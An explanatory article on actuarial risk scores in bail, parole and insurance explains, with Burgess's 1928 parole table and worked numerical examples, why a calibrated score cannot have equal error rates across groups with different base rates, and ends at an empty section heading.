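# Actuarial risk scores in public decisions: why a calibrated score cannot have equal error rates across groups

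## What an actuarial risk score is and how its errors are counted

An actuarial risk score is a number that estimates how likely an event is for one person, based on records of what happened to similar people. Insurers use these scores to set premiums, and judges and parole boards use them to decide whom to release. In *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, Stevenson and Cox (2026) count more than 1,000 US counties that use them for bail and at least 27 states that use them in sentencing. Some people with high scores never have the event, and some with low scores do. Much of the argument about whether the scores are fair concerns how these errors fall on different groups, such as men and women or Black and white defendants, and the two sides often count different things.

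### From records to a score

Whoever builds a score first chooses an outcome label, a recorded event to stand for what they want to predict. They sort past cases into sets with the same features on file, such as age or earlier convictions, and calculate how often the outcome occurred in each set. A new person's score is the rate for the set they fall into. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, call these sets bins, each with a probability attached. Their description fits modern software as well as paper tables, because no method can tell apart two people whose features on file are identical.

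Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, built one of the first such tables for parole in 1928. He took the records of 3,000 people paroled from three Illinois prisons and 21 items about each of them, including type of offence, nationality and number of associates. A man earned one point for each item that put him in a category with a below-average violation rate. Burgess then counted violations at each level of points. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) reprints his table for 1,000 of the men, in which 1.5% of those with 16 points or more violated parole, against 76% of those with four or fewer. A prisoner with ten points had a risk score of 34%.

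The choice of label affects what a score measures. Burgess counted minor and major violations together, and 28.5% of the men had one or the other. If he had counted only major violations, the figure would have been about 17% for the same conduct. Present-day scores often use a new arrest within a fixed period as the label, and an arrest depends on what the police did as well as on what the person did.

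The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What we mean by risk*, a US government guide, explains the word "actuarial" with the example of motor insurers, who found from their policyholders' records that age and past driving record strongly predicted accidents. Suppose, with invented figures, that 120 of every 1,000 drivers under 25 with one earlier accident make a claim within a year, and that the average claim costs $5,000. A new customer who fits that description gets a risk score of 12%, and the insurer expects to pay out $600 on the policy.

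### A short history

The method began in insurance. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley published a life table based on births and funerals in the city of Breslau. According to Cabinet magazine, of 1,000 children alive at age one, 855 were alive at two and 798 at three. Halley also showed how to calculate a premium from a person's age. Bellhouse found, in a history of the early English companies, that sellers of life insurance mostly ignored this mathematics. An exception was the Equitable Life Assurance Society, which opened in 1762 and based its premiums on the principles of the mathematician James Dodson. The Actuary Magazine's *The History of Actuarial Science* (2024) recounts that the Equitable gave its chief official the title of actuary. Bellhouse dates the industry's turning point to a crisis in 1770.

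Parole boards began using actuarial scores in the twentieth century. Hornell Hart proposed scoring parole candidates in 1923, Burgess scored them five years later, and Illinois prisons adopted Burgess's method in the early 1930s. No other state followed for decades. Stevenson and Cox trace these early tools to eugenic criminology, the belief that most crime comes from people of inferior heredity. They point out that Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society and included race or nationality among the factors he studied. They do not think these origins automatically discredit today's tools. Those tools no longer use race as an input, though many of their inputs correlate strongly with it.

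The best-known example today is COMPAS, a commercial program whose errors among Black and white defendants became the subject of a public dispute in 2016. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010) describes it as drawing on 15 factors, with about a third of the information coming from official records, a third from a questionnaire and a third from an interview. COMPAS reports its results on a scale from 1 to 10. To turn such a score into a probability, somebody has to check how often the outcome occurs at each point on the scale. Blomberg and colleagues give a simpler case from Virginia, where a researcher scored defendants awaiting trial from 0 to 10. Of those with a score of 0, 8% missed court or were arrested again, compared with 62% of those with a score of 7.

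### The table of outcomes

A score can take many values, but a parole board has to say yes or no. It therefore needs a threshold, the score above which it treats a person as high-risk. Suppose a board had set the threshold at 40% for the 1,000 men in Burgess's table, which means that everyone with nine points or fewer counts as high-risk. The percentages he printed then give these numbers of men:

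| | Violated parole | Did not violate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-risk | 202 (true positives) | 195 (false positives) | 397 |
| Labelled low-risk | 83 (false negatives) | 520 (true negatives) | 603 |
| Total | 285 | 715 | 1,000 |

"Positive" means that the outcome occurred, or that the label predicted it, whether or not the outcome is good. The table is complete only because Illinois had released all of these men. If a board had kept the 397 in prison, it would never have learned which of them would have violated.

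The table gives four quantities. The base rate is the share of the whole group that had the outcome, 285 of 1,000 (28.5%). The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled high-risk who had the outcome, 202 of 397 (51%). The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people *without* the outcome who were labelled high-risk, 195 of 715 (27%). The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome who were labelled low-risk, 83 of 285 (29%).

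The PPV and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because both involve the 195 men wrongly labelled high-risk. The false-positive rate is their share of everyone who turned out not to have the outcome, whatever their label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* wrongly defines it as a share of everyone predicted to have the trait. That calculation gives 195 of 397, or 49%, which is 100% minus the PPV.

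All of these except the base rate change with the threshold. If the board had labelled men high-risk only above a score of 50%, it would have given that label to 110 of them, of whom 76 violated. The PPV would rise to 69% and the false-positive rate would fall to 5%, but the false-negative rate would rise to 73%, because 209 of the 285 violators would be labelled low-risk.

### Who asks which question

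Most statistical tests of fairness calculate one of these quantities separately for each group and require the results to match. The tests hold different things fixed, so they are useful for answering different people's questions.

A judge deciding how much to trust a high-risk label wants to know what share of the people given that label will reoffend. That share is the positive predictive value (PPV), and predictive parity requires it to be equal across groups. If it is not equal, a high-risk label is stronger evidence that a defendant will reoffend in one group than in another.

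If the judge sees the score itself and not just a label, the matching condition is calibration within groups. In each group, the outcome must occur among people with the same score at a rate equal to that score. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s for every score s and group g, where Y = 1 when the outcome occurs, S is the score and G is the group. For example, 30% of the women with a score of 30% go on to reoffend, and so do 30% of the men with that score. Calibration also matters to insurers, because if scores are too low for some group of drivers, that group's premiums will not cover its claims. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that when the condition fails, a decision-maker has a clear incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group.

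Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses a weaker version of calibration, in which the rate at each score must be the same in every group but need not equal the score itself. This version suits a 1-to-10 scale. She also notes that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity. For example, the scores could be exactly right in both groups, with everyone above the threshold scoring either 50% or 90%. If 90 of the 100 high-risk people in one group have the lower score, that group's PPV is 54%. If 90 of the 100 in the other group have the higher score, its PPV is 86%. The PPVs differ because the high-risk label combines people with different risks, in different proportions in each group.

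A defendant who will not reoffend gains little from knowing that the high-risk label is right about most of the people who receive it. The false-positive rate matters more to this defendant, because it is the share of people who will not reoffend but are labeled high-risk anyway. The false-negative rate, the share of people who will reoffend but are labeled low-risk, matters more to potential victims. Error-rate balance, also called equalized odds, requires both rates to be equal across groups. Algorithmic fairness researchers often divide the criteria by whom they matter to. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) makes this division explicit, with predictive parity tending to matter more to the decision-maker and error-rate balance to the people being judged, particularly where their conduct responds to how the system treats them. But at the moment of decision nobody,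 perhaps not even the defendant, knows whether the defendant will reoffend, so nobody knows which of the two error rates applies to that person.

Kleinberg and colleagues apply the defendant's question to scores instead of labels. Balance for the negative class means that people without the outcome have the same average score in every group, and balance for the positive class means the same for people with the outcome. In Burgess's table, the men who violated had an average score of 45% and the men who did not had an average of 22%. To check balance, we would calculate those two averages for each group and compare them across groups. If premiums follow scores, balance matters to drivers who will never make a claim, because a higher average score among one group's claim-free drivers means that they pay more on average than another group's.

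Demographic parity requires that equal shares of each group be labelled high-risk or, in insurance, that average premiums be equal, regardless of outcomes. It matters to someone concerned with the group as a whole, such as a civil-rights organisation that wants to know how much of the detention or the cost falls on the group. Chouldechova thinks demographic parity suits hiring and admissions, but finds it hard to justify for predictions of reoffending and sets it aside.

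### Calibration is not accuracy

People who defend a score often call it accurate, which can mean either that it is calibrated or that it comes close to what each person actually does (overall accuracy). A calibrated score can have almost no overall accuracy.

If the Illinois board had ignored Burgess's 21 items and given every man a score of 28.5%, the score would have been calibrated for these 1,000 men, since 28.5% of them did violate. It would also have been nearly useless, because it would have given the board no reason to release one man before another. Similarly, if 30% of men and 10% of women reoffend, giving every man 30% and every woman 10% satisfies calibration within groups. A threshold of 20% would then label every man high-risk, including the 70% who would not reoffend, and would label no women high-risk.

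Calibrated scores can differ in overall accuracy. A common measure of accuracy is mean squared error, the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the predicted event occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect predictor has an error of zero. Giving everyone a score of 28.5% produces an error of 0.204. Burgess's table, which is also calibrated for the men he built it from, reduces the error to 0.158, which is still far from zero.

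Later tables did not do much better. Schuessler reports a test of 22 published parole tables, which compared each table's errors with those made by predicting the more common outcome for everybody. On average, the tables reduced errors by only 16%. Most candidates had scores close to the overall rate, and the information on file was not enough to separate them further.

It is easy to calibrate a score on the cases used to build it, but it may not stay calibrated on new cases, so it has to be tested on them. When the criminologist Michael Hakeem checked a 1938 Illinois table against 1,108 people paroled in 1939 and 1940, violations were consistently rarer than the table predicted, by about 13% on average.

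### The puzzle

Calibration within groups means that a given score indicates the same risk whatever a person's group. Error-rate balance means that people who stay out of trouble are equally likely to be wrongly labelled high risk, whatever their group. Both requirements seem reasonable, but even a careful builder with good data generally cannot meet both when the predicted outcome is more common in one group than another.

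*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) gives an invented example of 1,000 women and 1,500 men on parole. Half of the women fail, and so do two-thirds of the men. The false-positive and false-negative rates are both 40% for each sex, so error-rate balance holds, but a prediction of failure is right for 60% of the women who receive it and 75% of the men. The paper then adjusts the men's predictions so that a prediction of *success* is wrong equally often for both sexes. Error-rate balance no longer holds after this change, because the men's false-negative rate falls to 20% while the women's stays at 40%.

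The men and women in this example differed at the start only in their base rates. Nobody had used a biased input or treated the sexes differently. Kleinberg and colleagues and, independently, Chouldechova proved that whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no score can be both calibrated within groups and balanced in its errors.

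## Proofs that calibration and equal error rates conflict

### The testing debate of the 1960s and 1970s

Researchers who studied school and job tests ran into this conflict decades before the dispute over COMPAS. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by larger employers and by universities that took federal money, and critics soon asked whether admissions and hiring tests broke the law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the definitions of a fair test that followed. Machine-learning researchers arrived at several of the same definitions about forty years later.

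Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service proposed one of the first definitions of test bias. She fitted a single line predicting college grades from test scores, and called the test biased for a group if the line consistently predicted grades that were too high or too low for its members. By this definition, an unbiased test resembles a calibrated score, because a given test score predicts the same grades in every group. Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges and found little evidence of bias.

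In 1971 Thorndike objected that this definition ignored the unequal error rates that arise when one group succeeds more often than another. He wanted each group's share of places to be proportional to the share of its members who would succeed. Cole's *Bias in Selection* required applicants who would succeed if selected to have the same chance of selection in every group. For a risk score, this means equal false-negative rates.

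Cole worked out what each rule would do in several invented cases. In one, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. The same prediction line fits both groups, so the test passes Cleary's check, but 50% of the majority applicants and 31% of the minority applicants would succeed if admitted. Selecting the 100 applicants with the highest scores admits 23.9% of the majority and 4.5% of the minority. Thorndike's rule admits 13.3% of the minority, and Cole's own rule admits 16.4%. Her assumptions imply that, when selecting by highest score, applicants who would have succeeded have about a one-in-ten chance of a place if they are in the minority and a more than one-in-three chance if they are in the majority.

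Darlington had already proved in 1971 that such rules cannot agree. He wrote each one as a condition on r(G,S), the correlation between group membership and test score. The conditions also use r(G,Y), the correlation between group and later performance, and r(S,Y), the correlation between score and later performance.

- Cleary's rule requires r(G,S) = r(G,Y) / r(S,Y).
- Thorndike's rule requires r(G,S) = r(G,Y).
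- A third rule, which Cole's procedure satisfies, requires r(G,S) = r(G,Y) × r(S,Y).

Suppose that group and performance have a correlation of 0.2, and score and performance a correlation of 0.5. To be fair, the score must then have a correlation with group of 0.4 under the first rule, 0.2 under the second and 0.1 under the third. These three numbers are equal only if the score predicts performance perfectly (r(S,Y) = 1) or performance is unrelated to group (r(G,Y) = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions in 2016. The resemblance is close because, when all the variables are jointly normal, Darlington's first rule is a form of calibration and his third is a form of error-rate balance.

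In 1976, Petersen and Novick defined error-rate balance, along with the requirement that the high and low labels each be right as often in one group as in another. They rejected both as workable only in unusual circumstances. They argued that equal error rates require equal base rates, which Hutchinson and Mitchell found to be a mistake. In Berk and colleagues' invented data, for example, male and female parolees have equal error rates but different base rates. Equal error rates become impossible only in combination with a second requirement.

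Research on these definitions almost stopped after 1976. Several of its leaders concluded that choosing between definitions was a question of values, which statistics could not settle. In 2001, Cole called the results "ultimately disappointing".

### A worked example

A small example satisfies all the assumptions of the modern proofs. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and the outcome occurs for 50% of A and 30% of B. Each person scores either 0.7, which counts as high-risk, or 0.2. In group A, 600 people score 0.7 and 400 score 0.2. In group B, 200 score 0.7 and 800 score 0.2.

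| | A, outcome | A, no outcome | B, outcome | B, no outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.7 (high-risk) | 420 | 180 | 140 | 60 |
| Score 0.2 (low-risk) | 80 | 320 | 160 | 640 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 300 | 700 |

The score is calibrated within groups. In each group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 have the outcome (420 of 600 in A and 140 of 200 in B), as do 20% of those who score 0.2. The positive predictive value (PPV) is 70% for both groups, so predictive parity also holds.

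The error rates differ widely between the groups. In A, 180 of the 500 people without the outcome are labeled high-risk, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 36%. In B, 60 of 700 are, a rate of 8.6%. The false-negative rate (FNR), the share of people with the outcome who are labeled low-risk, is higher in B, at 53% compared with 16% in A.

Average scores show the same pattern. People without the outcome average 0.38 in group A and 0.24 in group B, while people with it average 0.62 and 0.43.

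The gap in false positive rates comes from the people who score 0.7. In both groups, three in ten of them will not have the outcome. Group A has three times as many people at that score, so it has three times as many false positives. It also has fewer people without the outcome, so its false positive rate is higher even though no member of A received a higher score than their record justified.

### The identity behind unequal labels

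Chouldechova showed that the gap follows from arithmetic that holds for every such table. Take a group of N people with base rate p.

1. The number of people with the outcome is pN. A share 1 − FNR of them receive the high-risk label, so there are (1 − FNR)·pN true positives.
2. The PPV is the share of high-risk labels that are right. For every true positive there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. With a PPV of 70%, that is three false positives for every seven true ones.
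3. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing by (1 − p)N, the number of people without the outcome, gives the false-positive rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV)/PPV] · (1 − FNR)

For group A this is 1 × (0.3/0.7) × 0.84 = 0.36. For group B it is (0.3/0.7) × (0.3/0.7) × 0.467 = 0.086. Both values match the table.

Suppose two groups have the same PPV but different base rates. The middle factor is then the same for both, but the first factor, the odds of the outcome, is larger for the group with the higher base rate. The groups therefore cannot have both equal false-positive rates and equal false-negative rates, unless the label produces no false positives or is given to nobody who has the outcome. Apart from those exceptions, predictive parity and error-rate balance are incompatible when base rates differ.

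The identity also shows how much equalizing one error rate across groups can worsen the other. Suppose a parole board wants to lower group A's false-positive rate to B's 8.6% while keeping the PPV at 70%. For group A, 1 − FNR would have to equal 0.086 ÷ (0.3/0.7), or 0.2. The board would miss 80% of the people in A who go on to have the outcome, up from 16%. It could reach the lower false-positive rate by randomly removing the high-risk label from about three-quarters of A's high scorers.

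### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the conflict remains even if a judge sees the score itself, without the information loss caused by a threshold. They assume that the score's builder knows the exact rate of the outcome for every combination of features on file. The builder may group people into bins in any way, even by drawing lots among people with identical files, and assigns a score to each bin. The theorem concerns calibration within groups and two balance conditions, which require the groups to have equal average scores among people who have the outcome and among people who do not. A score can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have the same base rate or the features on file predict the outcome perfectly.

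The proof has three steps.

**Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate.** If a score is calibrated within a group, 70% of the members who score 0.7 have the outcome, so their scores add up to the number of them who have it. In group A, 600 people score 0.7, and both totals are 600 × 0.7 = 420. The same holds in every bin, so the group's total score equals its total number of outcomes, which for group A is 420 + 80 = 500. Dividing both totals by the size of the group gives an average score equal to the base rate p.

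**The average then splits into two parts.** Let y be the average score of the group's members with the outcome, and x the average score of those without it. The first kind make up a share p of the group and the second a share 1 − p, so

p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)·x = p·(1 − y).

A perfect score would give 1 to everyone with the outcome and 0 to everyone else. The left-hand side is the total score given to people without the outcome, and the right-hand side is the total amount by which the scores of people with the outcome fall short of 1. These totals are equal for any calibrated score. Each is 190 points in group A and 170 in group B.

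**Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups.** Dividing by 1 − p gives x = [p/(1 − p)]·(1 − y) for each group, so that

[p_A/(1 − p_A)]·(1 − y) = [p_B/(1 − p_B)]·(1 − y).

This is true only if the odds are equal, which means that the base rates are equal, or if 1 − y is zero. In the second case, everyone with the outcome has a score of 1, because no score can be higher, and x is also zero, so everyone else has a score of 0. Prediction is then perfect, which completes the proof.

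The second step also shows that the base rate fixes the ratio between the two kinds of error. Group B's 170 misplaced points are spread over 700 people without the outcome, an average of 0.24 each, while the matching shortfall of 170 is spread over 300 people with the outcome, an average of 0.57 each. Group A has 500 people with the outcome and 500 without it, so both averages are 0.38. Groups with different base rates therefore have different ratios.

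Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) show this graphically in *On Fairness and Calibration*. With x on the horizontal axis and 1 − y on the vertical axis, all the calibrated scores for a group lie on a straight line through the origin with slope (1 − p)/p, which is 1 for group A and 2.33 for group B. Balance would put both groups at the same point, but the two lines meet only at the origin, where prediction is perfect. At the far end of each line is the score that assigns everyone in the group its base rate. A more accurate calibrated score lies closer to the origin, so improving accuracy reduces both kinds of error.

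Balancing the scores across the two groups would break calibration. Suppose people in B had the same average scores as people in A, 0.38 for those without the outcome and 0.62 for those with it. The average score in B would then be 0.7 × 0.38 + 0.3 × 0.62 = 0.45, whereas a calibrated score would average 0.30, the share of B with the outcome.

### What the exceptions allow, and whom the theorem binds

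One exception is perfect prediction, where everyone who will have the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. This score is calibrated, and both balance conditions hold because the average in every group is 1 for people who will have the outcome and 0 for those who won't. The other exception is equal base rates, where a builder can give everyone the base rate as a score. This score is also calibrated, and both balance conditions hold because everyone has the same score.

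The second of these scores is useless for choosing whom to release, though more informative ones may also satisfy the conditions. Equal base rates make balance possible but don't guarantee it. Suppose both groups had a base rate of 50%, group A kept its scores of 0.7 and 0.2, and everyone in group B scored 0.5 because there was too little data to tell them apart. Both sets of scores would be calibrated, but people without the outcome would have an average score of 0.38 in group A and 0.5 in group B.

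Perfect prediction depends on what information is recorded about each person. The theorem assumes that the builder of the score already knows the true outcome rate for every combination of features, so only new information about each person could improve prediction, not more cases of the same kind. The proof holds whether or not race or sex is recorded, because Kleinberg and colleagues treat group membership, when a score uses it, as one more feature. The proof also does not depend on how the outcome label was produced. If the label is a new arrest, the conflict concerns arrests, whether or not the police made them fairly.

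The argument also applies to human judges. A judge who relies on experience sorts defendants into sets, such as those who seem dangerous and those who seem safe, based on the file and the hearing. Even if the judge only says yes or no and never states a probability, the share of each set that reoffends can stand in for one. Suppose that defendants who seem dangerous reoffend equally often in both groups, and that the same is true of those who seem safe. If the base rates differ and the judge is sometimes wrong, the judge's mistakes must be distributed unequally between the groups. Replacing the algorithm with a person therefore cannot remove the conflict, although it can make the conflict harder to see, since few judges write down their estimates.

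### Labels and scores obey separate theorems

Chouldechova proves that, for labels assigned at one threshold, equal PPVs conflict with equal false-positive and false-negative rates. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a result about the scores themselves, with no threshold, in which calibration conflicts with equal average scores among people with the same outcome. Neither result rules out a calibrated score that produces labels with equal error rates, so the common summary that "calibration and equal error rates are incompatible" is slightly too strong.

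Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, give a general theorem about any single output, whether a label or a score. If the output indicates the same risk in both groups, has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, and leaves real uncertainty about that outcome, then the base rates must be equal. For a label, this means that equal error rates and equal reliability of both the high and the low label cannot hold together when base rates differ. For a score, the result is much like that of Kleinberg and colleagues, except that it requires the whole distribution of scores to match, while theirs requires only the averages to match. The theorem does not cover a case in which the score meets one condition and the label meets the other.

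The gap between the two results exists because a calibrated score can fail predictive parity when people with different scores share the high-risk label. In the worked example, everyone labelled high-risk scores 0.7, so the PPV has to be 70% in each group. Suppose better records split group A's 600 people at 0.7 into 400 at 0.8 and 200 at 0.5, while nothing changes for group B. The score is still calibrated, since the expected positive cases are 320 and 100, which add up to the original 420. With a threshold of 0.6, the PPV is now 80% in A and 70% in B, so predictive parity fails. The error rates, however, are closer together than before. A's false-positive rate falls from 36% to 16% and its false-negative rate rises from 16% to 36%, while B's stay at 8.6% and 53%.

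The error rates can even become equal. The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* gives an example with 50 people in each group. The outcome occurs for 40 people in the first group and 10 in the second. The high-risk label applies to all 50 of these people, along with two of the 10 others in the first group and eight of the 40 others in the second. Both groups have a false-negative rate of zero and a false-positive rate of 20%. The PPV is 95% in the first group (40 of 42) and 56% in the second (10 of 18). The score is calibrated in both groups if each person labelled high-risk gets their group's PPV as a score and everyone else gets zero.

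This example is consistent with both theorems. The PPVs are unequal, as Chouldechova's identity requires. The average scores also differ between the groups, at 0.95 and 0.56 among people with the outcome and 0.19 and 0.11 among people without it. Defendants who will not reoffend are equally likely to be labelled high-risk in either group, but the label is much weaker evidence that a person will reoffend in the second group. Reich and Vijaykumar work out when such an arrangement is possible.

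*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that when base rates differ, demographic parity also conflicts with calibration and, for any useful score, with equal error rates. Parity conflicts with calibration because a calibrated score averages 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B. The conflict with equal error rates follows from the share of a group labelled high-risk, which is p·(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)·FPR. If both error rates are the same in A and B, the two shares differ by (p_A − p_B)·(1 − FNR − FPR). Demographic parity requires this difference to be zero, which happens only if 1 − FNR equals FPR. People with the outcome are then just as likely to get the label as people without it, so the label carries no information about the outcome.

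### From error rates to sentences

Unequal error rates matter to defendants because of what happens after the label. Chouldechova models this with a deliberately simple rule. The law allows a range of sentences for an offence, and the judge gives the minimum to everyone labelled low-risk and the maximum to everyone labelled high-risk. (Her formula for the rule has the two cases the wrong way round, but her proof uses them as described here.)

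Consider the people in a group who will not reoffend. A share of them equal to the false-positive rate get the maximum and the rest get the minimum, so their average sentence is the minimum plus FPR × (maximum − minimum). Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives the difference among people who do not reoffend:

(maximum − minimum) × (FPR_A − FPR_B)

By the same reasoning, the difference among people who do reoffend is

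(maximum − minimum) × (FNR_B − FNR_A)

When the PPVs are equal, the group with the higher base rate generally has a higher false-positive rate and a lower false-negative rate. Its members therefore get longer sentences on average, whether or not they reoffend.

Sentences can differ between groups even without a sharp threshold. Chouldechova considers a sliding rule, under which the sentence rises steadily with the score. The difference between the groups then depends on the gap in their average scores, the quantity in the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. Suppose sentences range from 6 to 24 months and we apply both rules to the worked example, with the sliding rule adding 18 months times the score to the minimum.

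| Average sentence (months) | Threshold rule: A | Threshold rule: B | Sliding rule: A | Sliding rule: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who do not reoffend | 12.5 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 10.4 |
| People who reoffend | 21.1 | 14.4 | 17.2 | 13.8 |

Under the threshold rule, people in A who stay out of trouble serve five months more on average than their counterparts in B. The sliding rule reduces that gap to about two and a half months. Under both rules, the judge gives the same sentence to everyone with the same score, whether 0.7 or 0.2, so the whole difference comes from how many people in each group have each score.

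If the minimum is no imprisonment, the false-positive rate is the chance that someone who will not reoffend goes to prison. In the example, that chance is 4.2 times as high in A as in B.

The formulas also apply within any narrower set of defendants, such as people with no earlier convictions, provided that the error rates are calculated for that set. Whether a gap remains within the set depends on the data. Chouldechova found that one did in data from Broward County, Florida, so one group's more serious criminal records did not fully explain the gap there.

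Her model assumes that a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty, but some agencies use scores for other purposes. US federal probation officers, for example, have a tool meant to direct high-risk people towards efforts to reduce that risk. Where the label brings such help, the same arithmetic means that the group with the higher base rate gets more of it, and the people harmed by false negatives are those in the other group who needed help but did not get it.

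## Theorems on the size of the conflict and the ways around it

The proofs so far concern exact equality. No real score is exactly calibrated, and few people would object to error rates that differ by half a percentage point, so a court or an insurer might hope to meet every condition approximately. Later theorems show how closely all the conditions can be met at once, and what is lost by dropping one of the assumptions behind the conflict.

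### Near misses

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a second theorem for conditions that hold only approximately. Suppose that calibration within groups and both balance conditions may each fail by a small proportion ε. Then either the two base rates lie within f(ε) of each other, or people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

f(ε) = √ε · max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

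With a tolerance of 1%, f(ε) is 0.105, so either the base rates must be no more than 10.5 percentage points apart or people with the outcome must have an average score of at least 0.895. The square root in f makes this allowance grow quickly as the tolerance rises. For the base rates in the worked example, 50% and 30%, the theorem rules out nothing once the tolerance exceeds about 2.6%.

For a score that is exactly calibrated, a sharper statement is available. Smola and Smola split the difference between two groups' scores into a part that arises among people with the same outcome and a part that arises because the groups contain different numbers of each kind. Applied to average scores, with y for people with the outcome and x for people without it, their split gives

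p_A·(y_A − y_B) + (1 − p_A)·(x_A − x_B) = (p_A − p_B)·[1 − (y_B − x_B)].

The left-hand side is the average imbalance. The right-hand side is the gap in base rates, multiplied by how far the score falls short of fully separating the two kinds of people in group B. Both sides equal 0.162 in the worked example. With base rates 20 points apart, even approximate balance, with neither gap in average scores above 0.01, would require almost perfect prediction: y_B − x_B would have to be at least 0.95, and in the example it is 0.19.

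### An identity for the total

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, let calibration within groups fail too. They require only that the score be calibrated overall, so that 30% of all the people who score 30% have the outcome when both groups are counted together. They then add up three kinds of gap between the groups: the gap in outcome rates among people with the same score (miscalibration), the gap in average scores among people with the outcome, and the same gap among people without it. Each gap has a weight, which is the share of the population it concerns, multiplied by A's share of those people and by B's share. The total always satisfies

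weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = mean squared error × (A's share of people with the outcome − A's share of people without it).

In the worked example the mean squared error is 0.18. Group A supplies 500 of the 800 people with the outcome (62.5%) and 500 of the 1,200 without it (41.7%), a difference of 0.2083. The right-hand side is therefore 0.18 × 0.2083 = 0.0375, and the left-hand side agrees:

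| | Gap, A minus B | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, people with the outcome | 0.187 | 0.094 | 0.0175 |
| Average score, people without the outcome | 0.137 | 0.146 | 0.0200 |
| Outcome rate, people with the same score | 0 | 0.208 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.0375 |

The proof uses covariance, a measure of how strongly two quantities vary together. Here the covariance between membership of A and the outcome is 0.05, which is positive because the outcome is more common in A. A score that is calibrated within groups must have the same covariance with membership of A. Of this, 0.0125 arises because people with the outcome score higher and are more likely to belong to A, which would happen even if the score were perfectly balanced. The remaining 0.0375 is imbalance. A more accurate score separates people with the outcome from people without it more widely, so the first part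 grows and the imbalance shrinks. With perfect prediction the imbalance is zero, which recovers the exact theorem.

Better prediction therefore shrinks the total, but not necessarily every part of it. Suppose again that better records split A's 600 high scorers into 400 at 0.8 and 200 at 0.5. The mean squared error falls to 0.174 and the total to 0.0363. The gap among people without the outcome narrows from 0.137 to 0.113, but the gap among people with it widens from 0.187 to 0.211.

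Adjustments that lower accuracy have the opposite effect. If everyone in both groups received the overall rate of 0.4 as their score, both balance conditions would hold exactly. The mean squared error would rise to 0.24 and the total to 0.05. All of that total would be miscalibration, because a score of 0.4 would correspond to a 50% risk in A and a 30% risk in B. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only exchange one kind of unfairness for another. Elzayn and Goldin saw both patterns when they tried standard fairness methods on COMPAS data.

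Gaps in opposite directions cancel in the total, so it is a poor measure of how badly anyone is treated. Suppose the records contain no useful information about A's members, who therefore all score 0.5, while B's records are good enough to give 250 people a score of 0.9 and 750 a score of 0.1. A's average score is then 0.37 higher than B's among people without the outcome and 0.20 lower among people with it. Both gaps are larger than in the worked example, yet the total is smaller, at 0.0354. Elzayn and Goldin state that the identity does not make such offsets acceptable, and a regulator who worries about the largest gap would have to limit that gap directly.

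The total also depends on group size. If B had 100 members instead of 1,000, with the same proportions at each score, the total in the worked example would fall to about 0.012. A small total is therefore weak evidence that a small minority is treated fairly.

### Equalising one kind of error

Calibration within groups is compatible with one balance condition at a time, and Pleiss and colleagues describe how to achieve this. Their method makes the score worse for the group with the lower error. A random share α of that group receives the group's base rate as a score, whatever their records contain. The score stays calibrated because a random sample of the group has the outcome at the base rate. The share needed is

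α = (target error − current error) / (error if the whole group got its base rate − current error).

Suppose prediction is better than in the worked example, and everyone in both groups scores either 0.9 or 0.1. Half of A and a quarter of B score 0.9, which keeps the base rates at 50% and 30%. People without the outcome have an average score of 0.18 in A and 0.129 in B. To raise B's average to 0.18, α must be 0.051/0.171, or 30%. Of B's 1,000 members, 225 randomly chosen from those scoring 0.1 and 75 randomly chosen from those scoring 0.9 then get a score of 0.3 instead.

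Nobody in A benefits from this. Among people with the outcome, A's average score stays at 0.82 while B's falls from 0.70 to 0.58, which doubles the gap from 0.12 to 0.24. The total in the identity rises from 0.0188 to 0.0225.

Pleiss and colleagues object to their own method because it equalises errors only by harming one group and picks the people harmed at random. They also prove that no other calibrated score can equalise the chosen error with lower error rates, as long as the scores of the worse-predicted group cannot be improved. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) shows more generally that if two groups must have the same average loss from errors, the overall average cannot be lower than the best achievable for the group that is harder to predict.

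In many cases the method cannot be used. A calibrated score has its largest errors when it gives everyone in a group that group's base rate, which limits how much worse the score can be made. In the worked example, people without the outcome have an average score of 0.38 in A, and no calibrated score can raise the average for such people in B above B's base rate of 0.30. The other error cannot be equalised either, because the scores of people with the outcome fall short of 1 by 0.57 on average in B, while the average shortfall in A cannot exceed 0.50. Pleiss and colleagues found the same problem with COMPAS and concluded that the most useful change would be better data about the group with the larger errors.

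### Calibrated scores with equal-error labels

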